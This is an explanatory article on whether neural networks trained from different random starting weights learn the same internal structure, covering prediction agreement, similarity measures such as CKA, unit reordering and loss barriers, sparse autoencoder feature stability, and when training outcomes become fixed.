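# Do neural networks trained from different starting weights end up with the same internal structure?

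## What could it mean for two training runs to end in the same place?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, passes it through a series of layers, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, and on most standard tasks it works about equally well whichever random values it starts from. Whether it also produces the same internal structure each time is a separate question.

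In *Convergent Learning*, an early study of this question, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' top guess was correct for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images. These nearly equal scores don't show whether the networks learned the same features or quite different ones that happened to work equally well.

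### What training does

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a training system as an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture lays out the layers and their connections. The objective, usually called the loss, is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the data. The learning rule is some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

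θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which controls the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

The rule needs a starting value, θ₀. Programmers usually draw each starting weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and this draw is called the initialisation. The weights are random because if all the units in a layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical gradients and stay copies of one another.

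The data are a second source of randomness. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples and works through the data in random order. Image training often also adds random crops or flips. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) treat all this as noise, which changes the path a network takes through training even when its starting weights stay the same.

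A run is one complete training, from starting weights to final weights. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, the seed determines both the starting weights and which examples go into each batch. Comparing runs with different seeds therefore usually changes both, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. Earlier studies disagree about which matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) reviews studies that point to the starting weights, one that points to the data order, and one in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing everything. Jordan reproduced that last result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

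### Five levels of agreement

Two finished runs can match in accuracy, predictions on individual examples, representations, circuits, or weights. Much of the confusion about whether networks "converge" comes from using evidence about one of these levels to support claims about another.

Agreement is easiest to find in accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. They averaged 94.42% on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Even that small spread mostly reflected which images were in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. For this task and training recipe, all runs reach almost the same accuracy.

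Matching on individual predictions is a stricter standard than matching on accuracy. Suppose two classifiers each label 980 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, so both score 98%. If no picture is missed by both, they disagree on 40 pictures, or 4% of the test set. This is the most they can disagree, because they give the same answer wherever both are right. If they miss the same 20 pictures and there are only two labels, they agree on every picture.

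Real pairs tend to fall between these extremes. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) builds on an earlier observation that the rate of disagreement between two runs nearly equals their test error. In the invented case that would be 2%, which with two labels means that each classifier shares half its mistakes with the other. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) calls this kind of difference between equally accurate models "churn".

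Runs can differ widely on individual test images. Only 36.2% of Jordan's fully trained networks classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. Overall accuracy stays nearly constant because these differences mostly average out over the 10,000 test images. Jordan found that whether a fully trained network misclassifies one image is almost independent of whether it misclassifies another. If the errors were fully independent, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points across runs, and the measured value was 0.149.

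Language models trained from different seeds can also reach similar accuracy while answering individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds at a given model size, with two outliers among the fifty runs. They also compared the runs' individual multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. These models have at most 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the figure may not hold for large models.

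A representation is the pattern of activity that inputs produce in a layer. Two networks can also behave identically when their representations differ. Suppose a layer has two units. In one network, input A produces the activity (1, 0) and input B produces (0, 1), so the two patterns don't overlap. In a second network, A still produces (1, 0), but B produces (1, 1), which overlaps with A's pattern. Subtracting the second unit's activity from the first unit's turns the second network's patterns into the first network's. If the second network's output weights combine this subtraction with the first network's output weights, the two networks give identical outputs.

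Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity. These are simplified networks whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. In one demonstration, they arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. Conversely, changing W₂ alone can change the function without changing the hidden activity. The proof covers every optimal solution, regardless of how it is reached, so it doesn't show which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

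*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to contradict this because it derives functional similarity from representational similarity, but it defines functional similarity differently from Braun and colleagues. Under its definition, two representations are functionally similar for a task if both preserve the information the task requires. Representational similarity is the extreme case in which the task is to reconstruct the input, and information sufficient for that is sufficient for anything computed from the input. Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean a network's actual outputs, which also depend on the output weights. Their definition is the relevant one for asking whether two runs behave alike.

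Results in practice are mixed. When Li and colleagues compared units in two of their networks, some had a near-perfect match (a correlation close to 1), while for others the best match had a correlation of around 0.3. Simon and colleagues, reviewing the decade of work since, see a general trend towards similar representations across initialisations and even across architectures. They add that the extent of this trend is not fully known and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on which similarity score is used.

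A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Two networks match at this level if they compute their answers by the same steps, which requires more than holding similar information in a given layer. This kind of match is the hardest to check because someone first has to work out what each network is doing. So far researchers have done that completely only for small networks on simple tasks.

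Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights are the same network, so matching weights would settle the question. Training runs almost never end with matching weights, for the uninteresting reason that reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 96 units, which allows about 10¹⁵⁰ equivalent orderings of that layer alone. Researchers therefore either correct for reordering or ask the looser question of whether two networks lie in the same basin, a low-loss region of weight space in which straight lines between solutions stay at low loss. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) use both approaches, also measure plain distance between weights and similarity of representations, and caution that similar representations do not guarantee a shared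 basin.

### Universality and path dependence

The universality hypothesis, as researchers who study circuits call it, is the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits on similar tasks. Here, a feature is a property of the input that some part of the network tracks, such as an edge at a certain angle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, all runs learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, all runs draw on one family of features and circuits, but which members they use varies from run to run.

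Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. The networks they analyzed all used the same general method, which turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads off the answer. There are several ways to write the rearrangements as matrices, known as group representations, and across 50 seeds the networks differed in which ones they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues count this as evidence for weak universality and against strong. The representations were not equally likely, since two turned up most often and one never appeared. "Weak universality" therefore covers a wide range, from every solution in the family being equally likely to a few being much more common than the rest.

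Path dependence is a broader idea. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. The essay distinguishes eight strands, including variation between seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the recipe, such as those that would arise if two laboratories trained nearly the same model with different code. A recipe could lead every seed to the same solution and still lead to a different one after a modest change in the learning rate, so agreement across seeds would not by itself show that the details of training don't matter. Researchers still disagree about how path-dependent real training is.

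### Four meanings of "critical point"

Braun and colleagues use "critical point" in the calculus sense, to mean a place where the gradient is zero. In discussions of whether and when runs converge, the phrase tends to mean a threshold at which something about the outcome changes, and four different thresholds fit that description.

- The onset of stability is the time after which ordinary training noise no longer moves a run into a different basin. To find it, Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies on different data orders, and checked whether the results lay in one basin. For one small image classifier this became true 3% of the way through training, and for a larger one at 20%.
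- Grokking is a late, sudden rise in test accuracy, long after the network has fitted its training data. The threshold is the jump from a memorised solution to a general one. Chughtai and colleagues' networks showed it consistently across 50 seeds.
- Language models from different seeds first grow more alike in their next-word probabilities, then less alike, then slowly more alike again. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, place the second turn at about step 2,000, in training runs of 143,000 steps.
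- The fourth threshold is a model size. In the same experiments larger models grew alike again faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a certain size may be necessary. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which is too few to say where a threshold lies or whether it is sharp.

Results about one of these thresholds don't generalise well to the others. The onset of stability concerns copies of a network that share their weights until they split, so it isn't direct evidence about networks with different initialisations. Grokking happens within a single run, and Chughtai and colleagues' networks all grokked but learned different group representations. Only the two language-model thresholds involve comparing separately initialised runs, and the comparison is between their predictions.

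### Why the answer matters

If strong universality held, a researcher could take apart one small network and expect the findings to apply to others, including the large models people use. If it fails, Chughtai and colleagues argue, studying a single network is not enough to understand how networks in general do a task, and researchers should put more effort into automated tools that can examine each model of interest directly. A test score also reveals little about what a particular run will do on a particular input, and may reveal less about inputs unlike the test set. The Alignment Forum essay describes a trade-off for checking a model's safety. If path dependence is high, an inspection halfway through training is more likely to remain valid for the finished model, but two laboratories with slightly different recipes may get models that behave differently. If it is low, the laboratories'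 models should be more alike, but late changes in training may invalidate the early inspection's findings.

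## How can we tell whether two networks have learned the same thing inside?

### Comparing the weights

Subtracting one network's weights from the other's, the most direct comparison, can show differences even when both networks have learned the same thing. This can happen with only two hidden units. Suppose each unit applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If one unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output adds the two, the network computes |x|, the size of x without its sign. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order gives the same output for every x, but each of its hidden weights differs from the one in the same position in the first network, because the weights are (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1).

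Averaging the two sets of hidden weights gives (0, 0). The averaged network therefore outputs 0 everywhere, although it lies exactly halfway between two perfect solutions. The loss barrier puts a number on this kind of failure. For two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B and roughly equal losses, it is

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from the first network to the second, and the formula finds the highest loss along that line. In the |x| example, the network at position λ computes |1 − 2λ|·|x|. If the loss is the average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, it rises from 0 at either end to 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. Swapping the second network's units makes the two networks identical and reduces the barrier to 0.

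In a larger network, the swap for layer ℓ uses a matrix P that reorders the units. Replacing W_ℓ with PW_ℓ, the layer's added constants b_ℓ with Pb_ℓ, and W_ℓ₊₁ with W_ℓ₊₁Pᵀ leaves every output unchanged. Finding the right P is difficult. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier.

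Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to search for a good ordering.

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. Each layer becomes a standard assignment problem, like giving each of n workers one of n jobs, which computers solve quickly.
- Weight matching uses no data. It pairs units whose incoming and outgoing weights are alike. Reordering one layer changes which pairing is best in the next, so the method improves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes, usually within seconds or a few minutes.
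- The last method trains the ordering itself to make the halfway network's loss low. It gave the lowest barriers and took by far the most computation.

Ainsworth and colleagues reordered units to match across two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and brought the loss barrier between them down to zero, which they believe was a first. This is strong evidence that the networks agree at the level of weights, since the two runs differed in both initialisation and data order and still ended in the same basin after reordering. It supports a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues (2021) that most solutions SGD finds share a single basin after reordering. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but didn't remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the remaining barrier would be smaller in wider networks.

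A barrier that remains after reordering is hard to interpret. Weight matching is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known fast method is sure to find the best ordering, and the search may have missed it. Changes other than reordering can also leave a network's outputs the same. In the |x| network, doubling the first unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight changes no outputs. But averaging the weights of the original and this rescaled copy gives a network that outputs 1.125 at x = 1 instead of 1, even though the units were already in matching order.

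The architecture alone doesn't guarantee a zero barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two good solutions that stay separated under every possible reordering of their neurons. Ordinary training doesn't produce these solutions, so they conclude that the single basin, where it appears, results from how SGD searches. They also found that barriers between aligned networks are high at the start of training and fall gradually.

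Ainsworth and colleagues' method for merging more than two networks aligns each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unaligned networks may not lie in any basin, as with the |x| average, which outputs only zeros. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

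### Comparing the activity

Researchers can avoid the ordering problem by comparing representations instead. They show both networks the same n inputs and record a layer's activity in a table, with one row per input and one column per unit. To choose a score for how similar the two tables are, they must decide which differences to ignore, and column order is clearly one of them.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for also ignoring rotations and overall scale, and nothing more. Their score, centred kernel alignment or CKA, has a simple linear form. Let X and Y be the two tables, each shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

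CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared overlaps between every column of X and every column of Y. It also equals the overlap between two other tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list how strongly each input's activity pattern resembles each other input's. CKA is therefore high when the two networks arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another, whichever units do the work.

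Take four inputs and three possible response patterns:

- a = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- b = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Each pattern averages zero and has a squared length of 4, and the overlap between any two is zero. Suppose one network's layer is X = [a, b], where one unit responds as a and the other as b, and a second network's layer is Y = [b, a]. The matrix YᵀX has two entries of 4 and two of 0, so the numerator is 32. XᵀX and YᵀY each have norm √32, so the denominator is also 32 and the score is 1. If the second network's layer is [a, c] instead, the only nonzero entry in YᵀX is the 4 from the overlap between the two copies of a. The numerator falls to 16 and the score to 0.5.

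If we plot each input's two activities as a point, the four inputs sit at the corners of a square in all three networks. Input 1 is diagonally opposite input 4 in [a, b] and [b, a], but it is diagonally opposite input 3 in [a, c], so [a, c] has a different arrangement of inputs.

Older scores, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignore every invertible linear change to a layer, including stretching some directions and shrinking others. This is appealing because the next layer's weights can undo any such change. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, and the activity patterns are linearly independent, any score of this kind gives the same value whatever the network has learned. They also argue that a score should take into account how much activity varies along each direction, because gradient descent learns first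 along the directions with the most variation, and networks with different initialisations develop similar high-variation directions.

### What the comparisons found

Li and colleagues compared their four ImageNet networks by correlating the activity of individual units across the validation images. In the first layer, 17% of the units in one network had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in another. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Matching units by mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same pairs.

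Some of this mismatch could arise because networks divide the same work differently. In an example from Li and colleagues, one network might use six units to represent human faces while another uses five, which leaves one unit without a match. To allow for this, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict one unit fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 were enough in the second. Predictions in the next three layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they didn't fully understand. They concluded that training runs learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that small groups of units in different networks often represent the same information but divide it differently among the units.

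Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned matching groups into a formal test. Two groups of units match if weighted sums of the units in either group can reproduce every unit in the other to within a chosen tolerance ε, measured as a fraction of that unit's activity. Their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removes any that the remaining units in the other layer can't reproduce, until there are none left to remove. The score is the share of units that remain.

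Wang and colleagues trained five networks per experiment, using two standard families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in the more accurate networks. Wang and colleagues don't count either result as evidence of a common internal solution, because both networks receive the same images and must produce the same labels. They end by asking whether the networks really differ or whether their measure is the wrong one.

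A year later, Kornblith and colleagues reported more favourable results. Using CKA, they could match a layer in one trained network to the corresponding layer in a network with a different initialisation or width, where the earlier scores failed. They also found that wider networks learned more similar representations. Matching layers this way does not show that they are close to identical, because a layer only has to resemble its counterpart more than it resembles the other network's other layers.

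A fourth comparison falls in between. Dong, Liu and Hu (2019), in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, used a linear map from one network to predict the second-to-last layer of another, and measured how much of the variation it explained. Across several architectures, the average was 63% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and 54% to 66% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes. They took this as evidence that the representations are not equivalent, but one could as easily take it as evidence that the networks have much in common.

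### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement can come from the measures themselves. Suppose network A has two units whose responses to four inputs are (4, 2, −2, −4) and (2, 4, −4, −2), and network B has two units with (4, 2, −4, −2) and (2, 4, −2, −4). In terms of the earlier patterns, A's units are 3a + b and 3a − b, while B's are 3a + c and 3a − c. The networks share one strong pattern, and each also has a weaker pattern that the other lacks. Here is how this invented pair scores:

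| Measure | What it compares | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit correlation (Li and colleagues) | Each unit with its best single partner | 0.90 |
| Explained variance (Dong and colleagues) | Each unit with the best weighted sum of the other network's units | 90% |
| Linear CKA (Kornblith and colleagues) | The arrangement of the inputs, with large directions counting most | 0.99 |
| Subspace match at tolerance 0.3 (Wang and colleagues) | The share of units that the other network can rebuild closely enough | 0 |

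The score is zero because of the cut-off. Network B can rebuild all of A's first unit except the b part, which leaves an error of about 0.32 of the unit's length. That is just over the tolerance, so the unit fails, as do the other three. At a tolerance of 0.32, all four would pass and the score would be 1. CKA has no cut-off, and it squares the overlaps, so the strong shared pattern outweighs the weaker ones.

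Real layers may well also have large directions in common and many smaller ones that vary from run to run. That would explain why the studies found high CKA, middling explained variance and almost no close matches. It can't be the whole explanation, since the studies also used different architectures and datasets.

Which result to believe depends on whether the small directions, those along which activations vary little, matter to the network. Kornblith and colleagues have a reasonable case for counting them less, since the large directions are more consistent across networks and determine most of the distance between inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that the next layer applies its own weights, so it can amplify a small direction as easily as a large one. Settling the question for a particular network would require checking what its later layers do with the small directions.

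### Scores before any training

A similarity score for two trained networks means little unless we also know the score for two untrained networks of the same design. Untrained networks can resemble each other because they receive the same inputs and process them in similar ways.

Two very wide untrained layers would have a CKA close to 1 without having learned anything. Let X hold the inputs as rows and let a layer multiply them by random weights W, so that its activity is XW and the resemblances between inputs are XWWᵀXᵀ. If the layer has m units and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1/m, WWᵀ approaches the identity matrix as m grows, and the resemblances approach XXᵀ, those of the raw inputs. With ReLU units the resemblances approach a different limit, but it is also the same for both layers.

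Greater width alone raises the similarity score. This complicates the finding that wider networks learn more similar representations, because some of the increase could have been there before training.

More recent work suggests that the resemblance between untrained networks also carries through to trained ones. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) measured neighbour overlap, which is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two networks' representations share. The overlap between randomly initialised models correlated with the overlap between their pretrained versions, at 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision model families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text model families. So the score for two trained networks partly reflects how similar their architectures are. Because the comparison is between model families, the correlation doesn't show that particular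 starting weights determine what a network learns.

The simplest safeguard is to report the similarity score for untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs, and to count only the trained networks' increase over that score as evidence that they learned the same thing.

### High scores, different computations

Networks A and B have a CKA of 0.99, but weighted sums of their units can separate the inputs in different ways. Subtracting A's second unit from its first gives 2b, which separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. The same subtraction in B gives 2c, which separates inputs 1 and 4 from inputs 2 and 3. No weighted sum of B's units produces b. B's units still contain the information, because multiplying a by c gives b, but extracting it would take a further nonlinear step. A task that depends on b is therefore nearly solved at this layer in A, but not in B.

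Conversely, Braun and colleagues showed that linear networks can produce identical outputs from different hidden activity. Multiplying the first unit's activity in [a, b] by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new layers is 0.71. Dong and colleagues point out that two classifiers can sort every image identically even when no linear map relates their outputs. A classifier picks the category with the highest output, so applying the same increasing function to all the outputs, even a nonlinear one, never changes its choice.

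Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is also a poor guide to whether networks can be combined. They took 14 pretrained image models, made versions of each for eight classification tasks, and merged pairs of versions of the same model by arithmetic on their weights, for 392 merges in all. How well the merged model kept its abilities had a correlation of 0.25 with CKA between the two versions and 0.67 with neighbour overlap. CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of inputs, seems to miss some local structure that matters for merging, though merging versions of one pretrained model is easier than merging networks with separate initialisations.

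Scores like these can show that two layers hold similar information in a similar arrangement. Researchers typically look for a shared circuit by changing or removing parts of each network and checking how the output changes. For language models, they also match attention heads between seeds and measure how much the output distributions differ.

### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Single units are often awkward to compare because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It turns an activity pattern h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the pattern from that list:

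z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes the rebuilt pattern ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original network's activity. Researchers treat each direction as one feature, which they can often describe in words. One way to compare two networks is to extract features from each and count the matches.

But the autoencoder has its own initialisation, which also affects the features it finds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained autoencoders with different numbers of features (widths) on the output of one of Google's Gemini text-embedding models, then retrained three of them with new seeds. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. The share of features with a match in the retrained autoencoder was 91.8% at width 512, 87.0%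 at width 4,096 and 54.5% at width 32,768. The embedding model was the same throughout, so the mismatches came entirely from changing the autoencoder's seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that smaller autoencoders have more features in common. The similarity of matched features had two peaks, one for features with a close counterpart and one for "orphans" whose match was nearly unrelated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar split on a larger scale when they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the seed. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features appeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

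The features that seldom reappear also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Individual unstable features were unpredictable from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activity space. A decade earlier, Li and colleagues found something similar for ordinary units, with groups of units in different networks covering the same region but dividing it differently.

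Researchers disagree somewhat about why this happens. Peng and colleagues think language models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that autoencoders recover the most common ones first. Their evidence is that about 70% of the features at width 4,096 had a match in every larger autoencoder they trained, and that common features were more likely to last. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that in some regions many sets of features fit equally well, so there may be no single right list to recover. Both views can be correct if the common features are fixed and the rare ones are ambiguous, which is roughly what both sets of experiments show.

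A conclusion drawn from a list of features can still hold when the list itself is unstable. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations and found that features from different autoencoder seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. But its measure of where causal effects are located was stable across separately trained physics networks.

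Autoencoders trained on the same network from different seeds learn partly different features, which limits what a match count can show about two networks. Peng and colleagues found that two such autoencoders of width 32,768 had 54.5% of their features in common, so a 50% match between autoencoders of that width on two different networks would be only slightly lower. They also found about 11,000 matching features, or about 8%, between autoencoders of width 131,072 on two different embedding models, using the correlation between features' activity as the test. They didn't repeat the seed experiment at that width, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the models and how much from the autoencoders.

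## Is there a point in training after which the outcome is fixed?

Comparing two networks after training shows how much they differ, but not when they diverged. Researchers study the timing by using pairs of networks that are identical up to a chosen point in training.

### The branching experiment

The standard version comes from Frankle and colleagues and has four steps.

1. Give a network random starting weights and train it for t steps.
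2. Copy it, so that there are two networks with identical weights.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order and its own random changes to the images.
4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the finished copies.

A high barrier means that the noise after step t was enough to send the copies into different basins, while a barrier near zero means that ordinary training noise could no longer do so. Repeating the experiment with different values of t shows when training becomes stable to this noise.

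In a model with a single weight w, the same change can alter the outcome at the start of training but not later. Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)², which is 0 at w = 1 and w = −1, and 1 midway between them at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies w by 1 + 0.4(1 − w²). A run that starts at 0.01 ends at 1. Subtracting 0.02 at the start makes the run begin at −0.01 and end at −1, and the loss barrier between the two results is 1. After ten steps, the first run has reached about 0.28. Subtracting 0.02 at that point moves it to about 0.26, and it still ends at 1.

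The curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes, explains the switch. One training step multiplies a small gap between two copies by roughly 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. At w = 0 the curvature is −4, so each step multiplies the gap by 1.4. At w = 1 the curvature is 8, so each step shrinks the gap to a fifth of its size.

### Early results for image classifiers

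Frankle and colleagues ran the experiment on five image classifiers. They judged whether two copies of a network were in the same low-error region by how much the test error rose along the straight line between their weights.

| Network | Images | Share of training before the onset of stability |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
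| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The two ImageNet networks took much longer to become stable, even as a share of their total training. They differ from the others in size, data and training recipe, so the table can't show which of these is responsible.

Copies made late in training might end up similar only because they have less time left to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues ran a control for training length. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained every copy for as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original network. They also ran a version with a constant learning rate, since most recipes lower the rate late in training and smaller steps would slow any drift. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier still fell to zero for copies made after two or three epochs out of 200, or 1% to 1.5%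 of training. Other image classifiers gave similar results.

The network keeps developing useful features long after ordinary noise has stopped affecting which basin it ends up in. Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to some epoch, then switched to a linear approximation of it, which can recombine the features the network already has but can't form new ones. Switching after three or four epochs produced at most a third as many errors as switching at the start, but to match a fully trained network they had to wait until somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90.

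Copies in the same basin still disagreed on some test images, though less than copies in different basins did, and the later they split, the more they agreed. An early onset of stability therefore means that the basin is fixed early, but the finished networks' answers to particular inputs can still differ.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) later repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-110, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, and again found that copies become linearly connected after an early split. It also argues that changes in curvature can confine a network to part of a low-loss region, even where the loss doesn't rise, and that this effect matters more late in training.

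*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that linearly connected copies are most similar in the top singular vectors of their weight matrices, which are the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs most. These directions stop changing before training ends. Early similarity in them might keep copies in the same basin, but the evidence is a correlation, so the similarity could also be a by-product of sharing a basin.

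### Changing a single weight

In these experiments, fresh noise enters at every step after the split, which makes it hard to tell how large a disturbance has to be, or when it has to happen, to change the outcome. Kwok and colleagues removed the noise by training both copies on the same batches in the same order, with the same random changes to the images, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results. When they disturbed neither copy, the finished networks were identical.

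They then perturbed one copy once, at step t, and trained both to the end. A 1% perturbation is about 1% as large as the network's starting weights. They set its direction using either the gradient from one extra batch, which imitates a single additional training step, or random noise spread across all directions. The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, trained for 25,000 steps to about 89% test accuracy, with three runs for each setting.

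At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights, and the copies still ended in different basins when only one weight was changed. This change is well below the rounding differences ordinary hardware introduces, so two runs with the same seed can end in different basins unless the programmer forces the hardware to repeat its calculations exactly.

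This sensitivity fades quickly. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training (step 125), they caused much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only perturbations about 10% of the size of the initialisation produced any barrier.

A falling learning rate can't explain the early part of this change. The recipe raised the learning rate over the first 2% of training and lowered it afterwards, so it was still rising at the 0.5% mark. Copies disturbed at that point had nearly all of their training ahead, including the period with the largest steps, but they still stayed closer together than copies disturbed at the start.

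These results make it hard to name one moment at which the outcome becomes fixed. As training goes on, a run can absorb larger and larger disturbances without changing basin. The onset of stability is the point at which it can absorb more than ordinary training noise, and that point would come earlier for a smaller disturbance and later for a larger one. The kind of disturbance also matters. At the start of training, random noise and a push along a gradient both gave high barriers, but later the networks withstood random noise better.

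Kwok and colleagues call the early sensitivity a "butterfly effect", after the idea in chaos theory that a tiny disturbance can grow into a large difference. The term describes the outcome better than it describes how the difference grows. In the simplest chaotic systems, gaps grow exponentially, as the gap in the one-weight example does near zero. In the ResNets, neither the distance between the copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and each followed nearly the same curve whatever the size of the original perturbation.

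Training was less sensitive to perturbations when the network was wider and shallower, or when the learning-rate warm-up was ten times as long. Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but perturbations at initialisation still caused barriers. The optimiser and weight decay also had some effect.

### Could the copies differ only in the order of their units?

Kwok and colleagues also tried to remove the barriers by reordering units with the weight-matching and activation-matching methods from *Git Re-Basin*, but neither method reduced them.

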